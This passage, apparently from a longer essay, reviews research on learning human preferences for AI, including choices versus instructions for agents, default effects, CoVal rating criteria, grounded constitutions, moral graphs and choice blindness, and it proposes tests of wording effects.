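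The community toolkit would be a convenient place to start. Its designers could include two versions of each question, have supporters and opponents approve both, and randomly assign one to each community. A single global assembly couldn't run this test on itself, so its organisers would need the results before choosing a question.

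## Learning from choices and from reasons

A developer could infer what people want from their choices, or ask for the reasons behind their judgments and write rules from those, instead of asking whether they approve of a rule. Either method would reduce the problem of wording only if people's choices or reasons depend less on presentation than their approval does.

### Predicting choices from choices

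Economists use the term **revealed preference** for the ranking that would explain a person's choices. If someone keeps choosing short answers when longer ones are available, their revealed preference is for short answers, even if they say they like detail.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more from choices or from instructions. They analysed data from 267 adults in the United States, who chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between lotteries for them, and they could look back at their choices while writing. They had a reason to write clearly because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Ellis and Huang gave each participant's choices to one copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Each copy then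 predicted that participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

| What the AI agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices from harder pairs were enough to match the instructions. Easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better, revealed little because nearly everyone chose the same way.

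Choices had a small advantage over instructions of three percentage points, which is less than half a lottery pair per person. The advantage looks larger when compared with the gains over the 65% that the agent achieved with no information, since instructions added 6 points and choices added 9.

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. But instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own, so length alone doesn't make instructions predict well.

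Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices helped most for people who often departed from standard theory, for instance by showing the Allais paradox, the pattern that Savage found in his own answers about lotteries. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such departures per person. For people with none, choices did better by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. For people with all four, their estimates imply an advantage of about 7 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Pure guessing could also produce the departures, but it would narrow the gap, because it would make people equally hard to predict from either source. Carelessness is harder to rule out, because a careless person might write poor instructions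 and still choose with some consistency.

Participants could not reliably tell which method suited them. When asked to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

The design favours choices in one respect, because it measures success by further choices of the same kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. An agent that learned from such a student's choices would keep choosing the safer bet and score well, even though the student's prices implied a preference for the long shot. Savage decided that one of his answers was an error, and an agent that learned from his original answers would have repeated the error. So the experiment shows that choices predict further choices slightly better than instructions do, but it doesn't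 show that choices are a better guide to what people would endorse.

A developer might give an agent both kinds of information, and the two can conflict. When they conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whoever selects the model is therefore also deciding, perhaps without knowing it, how much weight to give to what people say.

### Defaults, marketing and impatience

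Choices also depend on how options are presented. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which reflect a person's actual interests. They describe four companies where the default affected pension enrolment, as it did at the firm Goldin and Reck studied. After six months, 25–43% of new employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86–96% when they were enrolled unless they opted out.

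Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that choices may not reflect people's interests: accepting a default, complexity, lack of personal experience, marketing, and delayed consequences. All five are likely when people use AI. A user may leave an assistant's memory on because that was the default, or because the settings are hard to follow. Few people have let an agent manage their money long enough to know whether they like it.

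Delay alone can make one person's choices conflict. Suppose that trying a homework problem alone takes a student 4 units of effort now and brings a benefit worth 6 tomorrow. Like many people, the student counts anything in the future at half its value. When planning next week's work, the student weighs a benefit of 3 against an effort of 2 and sets the AI assistant to withhold answers. On the evening itself, the effort counts in full, so the student weighs 3 against 4 and asks for the answer. The setting and the request reveal opposite preferences, but records of use would contain many more requests than settings, so a developer who counted them would conclude that students want immediate answers.

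Beshears and colleagues discuss six partial remedies. One is to require an active decision, with no default. This removes the default's influence, but somebody still has to word the options. Another is to ask people what they prefer, which brings back the problem that observing choices was supposed to avoid.

### Users and citizens

Even when people choose carefully, they may be answering a different question from the one a developer needs to ask. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) imagine a model that faithfully helps its users win votes and, under competitive pressure, becomes so persuasive that it damages public debate. They expect most people to agree that such a model would be bad for society.

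Suppose two campaigns are level, and using the model would win either of them 3 points of support from the other. Each does better by using it, whatever its rival does. If both use it, they are level again, but voters have to put up with automated persuasion from both sides. Both campaign managers might therefore vote for a ban and still buy the model while it is legal. These choices are consistent because buying the model affects only what their own campaign does, while a ban would apply to both. Someone looking only at sales figures would see the demand for the model and miss the managers' support for a ban.

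People's everyday choices don't reveal their views on many questions about AI behaviour. Hardly anyone has had to decide whether an assistant should alert a confused user's family, and nobody can choose between living in a society where assistants do this and one where they don't. Developers can create artificial choices by showing people two responses, but a record of which one people preferred doesn't show why. The preferred response might have been kinder, shorter or more accurate, and each explanation would suggest a different rule.

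### Rating criteria

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to record people's reasons as well as their choices. Participants in OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people ranked four responses to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size of the rating showed how much the person cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

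A response earns a score by meeting criteria that people rated highly and avoiding those they rated negatively. Each criterion it meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root limits the influence of numbers. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 9, it contributes 9. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote, so a single enthusiast can count for three quarters as much as 16 moderate supporters.

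To validate the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering on about 75% of pairs. If 70% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair, a score that identifies that response 75% of the time will match an individual's preference 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. Much of the remaining error would then come from disagreement among people, which no single score can remove.

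The 75% may overstate the agreement, however, because one of the three responses to each prompt was a language model's rewrite, produced to satisfy the criteria. On the original responses, which included no such rewrites, agreement with the crowd was only 61%, even though the criteria came from the same people who had ranked those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses differ too much for a straightforward comparison.

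### Turning "avoid" into "do"

The researchers also produced a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. A language model first rewrites every criterion so that its rating is positive. For a prompt about universal basic income, participants negatively rated a response that "hints that those less-well off are lazy". The core version turned this criterion into an instruction not to imply that less well-off people are lazy.

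The rewriting treats a rating of −8 for doing something as equal to a rating of +8 for not doing it. The two statements are logically equivalent, but people may not rate them equally strongly. Someone might be appalled by a response that insults the poor, yet see little merit in one that doesn't, because most responses don't. If the other criteria score 7, 6, 6 and 5, a reversed criterion scored at +8 ranks first. If people shown the reversed wording would have rated it only 4, it would rank fifth and be dropped.

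Some rewrites also change the content. For a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, one original criterion was to "avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes". The core version rewrites this as challenging them, so a response that only refuses the request would satisfy the original but not the rewrite.

The sign of a rating is also easy to misread. One criterion with a negative rating begins "Do not mention Senegal", and its author presumably wanted the response to mention Senegal. But a participant who wrote "Do not lecture the user" and rated it −8 might have meant that lecturing was bad, in which case reading the rating the same way would reward lecturing.

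A test could use 100 criteria, each written in both forms, with chance deciding which form a participant sees. If *p* is the average rating of the "do" form and *n* the average rating of the "avoid" form, the assumption requires *p* = −*n*. When it fails, two quantities help to show why:

- strength of feeling = (*p* − *n*) / 2
- shift due to wording = (*p* + *n*) / 2

With *p* = 4 and *n* = −8, the strength is 6 and the shift is −2, which means people react more strongly to the fault than to its absence. A positive shift would suggest that people rate most things generously, much as some people agree with any statement. The two tendencies could cancel out across the dataset, so the researchers should look at the shift for each criterion as well as the average.

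If ratings have a standard deviation of 5, the researchers would need about 200 ratings of each form to estimate *p* + *n* to within about 1 point. That makes 40,000 ratings, or 40 from each of 1,000 people. The original survey asked each person for as many as 120. Repeating a few criteria unchanged would show how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same. The researchers could then select the core criteria twice, once with the ratings from each form, and count the prompts for which the selection changes.

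### From reasons to a constitution

CoVal's criteria apply to one prompt at a time. *Beyond Preferences* introduces Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that turns people's reasons into general principles. The method builds on Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model guesses the principles behind people's choices between responses.

Guessing an annotator's reasons from a choice alone can go wrong. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator wrote that the longer response was considerate, while the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. An observer who saw only the choice might conclude that the annotator likes detail.

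The grounded method gives the language model these reasons to rewrite as principles. The researchers group similar principles, have a model summarise each group, and keep the principles that best predict which responses annotators preferred. They also add principles from a separate source, PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave.

The researchers showed 51 people two lists of ten principles, one from each method. Of these, 41 preferred the grounded list for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. With so few people, the margin of error is about 11 points, but the majority is clear.

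It is less clear that the annotators' reasons led people to prefer the grounded list. Half of that list came from the general statements, which the other list didn't use. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who favoured the grounded list, and those themes were much more common in the general statements than in the annotators' reasons. People may therefore have preferred the list because the researchers had asked PRISM participants a broader question. Comparing it with a third list, based on choices and reasons but not on general statements, would distinguish between the two explanations.

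In a separate survey, another 50 people rated principles one at a time, and the grounded list lost its advantage. The lists did not differ significantly in how far people agreed with the principles personally or thought them suitable for governing AI. This resembles a procedure reversal, but it can be explained without assuming that people's preferences were inconsistent. The list inferred from choices includes both "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic". Each is unobjectionable on its own, but someone who reads the whole list can see that it repeats itself and never mentions false or harmful information. Voting on separate statements, as in the 2023 constitution, cannot show what a list leaves out.

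*Beyond Preferences* treats the result as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify. That seems right, because a language model has reworded their reasons twice by the time those reasons become principles.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues had earlier interviewed people to learn the reasons behind their verdicts. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had attended to. It then summarised what mattered to them on a "values card", which they could edit.

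GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from the value on one card to the value on another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The result, which they call a **moral graph**, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They found the leading value for a situation using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. It ranks a value higher when the values it improves on are also well supported.

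Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. But the stories are a strong form of framing, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

Writing every story in both directions would test whether an arrow reflects participants' judgement of the values or GPT-4's storytelling. Half the participants would read about someone who moves from giving advice to helping people reach their own decision, and the other half would read the reverse. If 80% say the first person became wiser and only 20% say the same of the second, the arrow reflects a judgement about the values, but if 80% say it of both, the arrow reflects the storytelling. The graph contained just one small cycle, but that is reassuring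 only if participants had a fair chance to endorse the reverse of each arrow.

### Whether reasons are steadier than verdicts

People can readily give reasons for a view they didn't express. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a Swedish park a survey of moral statements on a clipboard. A hidden strip of paper let the researchers reverse two statements after participants had rated them. For instance, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. Participants with stronger opinions noticed more of the reversals, but they still missed 31% when their ratings were at the ends of the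 scale.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same with AI responses. Fifty people chose the better of two responses and explained their choice on the next page, which sometimes showed the rejected response in place of the chosen one. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

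These experiments do not show that people invent all their reasons. Someone who sees good arguments for and against surveillance can sincerely give either set. Wu's participants had read unfamiliar texts that may have differed little in quality, and they could see only one when they explained their choice. Some of their explanations still fitted the response they had originally chosen. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) that people in Argentina were less confident about swapped answers even when they hadn't noticed the swap. The swaps also left their voting intentions unchanged, unlike in Sweden.

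The experiments do weaken one kind of evidence, participants' approval of the values cards that a chatbot wrote for them. If people will defend a view they never expressed, they may also approve a card that is inaccurate. Klingefjord and colleagues could test this by showing some participants a card from a stranger's interview and asking whether it expresses what they care about.

Reasons may still change less than verdicts when a question is reworded. The town resident has ten evenly balanced considerations about Sunday opening. A wording that makes those on one side more likely to come to mind shifts the verdict even more, because a resident who recalls two reasons for one side and one for the other reports only the side with two. If an organiser asks many such residents for their reasons, all ten considerations will come up under either wording, and only the number of mentions will change.

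The study that Dabbagh discusses is consistent with this, since framing did not affect which features of a case people considered relevant. If the pattern holds for AI, organisers can rely more on a list of criteria than on the ratings attached to it, though CoVal's scores depend on both.

The order of the questions probably matters too, because people asked for reasons may defend the answer they have just given, as Zaller and Feldman's respondents perhaps did. CoVal's participants ranked the responses before rating the criteria. Wu suggests that annotators should state their criteria before choosing. Hitzig and colleagues could try Wu's order with a random half of participants and see whether the ratings change.

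They could also check whether the ratings reflect the particular person who gave them. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, fits with related attitudes and predicts what the person chooses. In the validation study, 685 of the original participants ranked new responses to prompts for which they had already rated criteria. If a person's own ratings predict their rankings better than a stranger's ratings do, they capture something specific to that person. If not, people may simply be recognising criteria that sound sensible.
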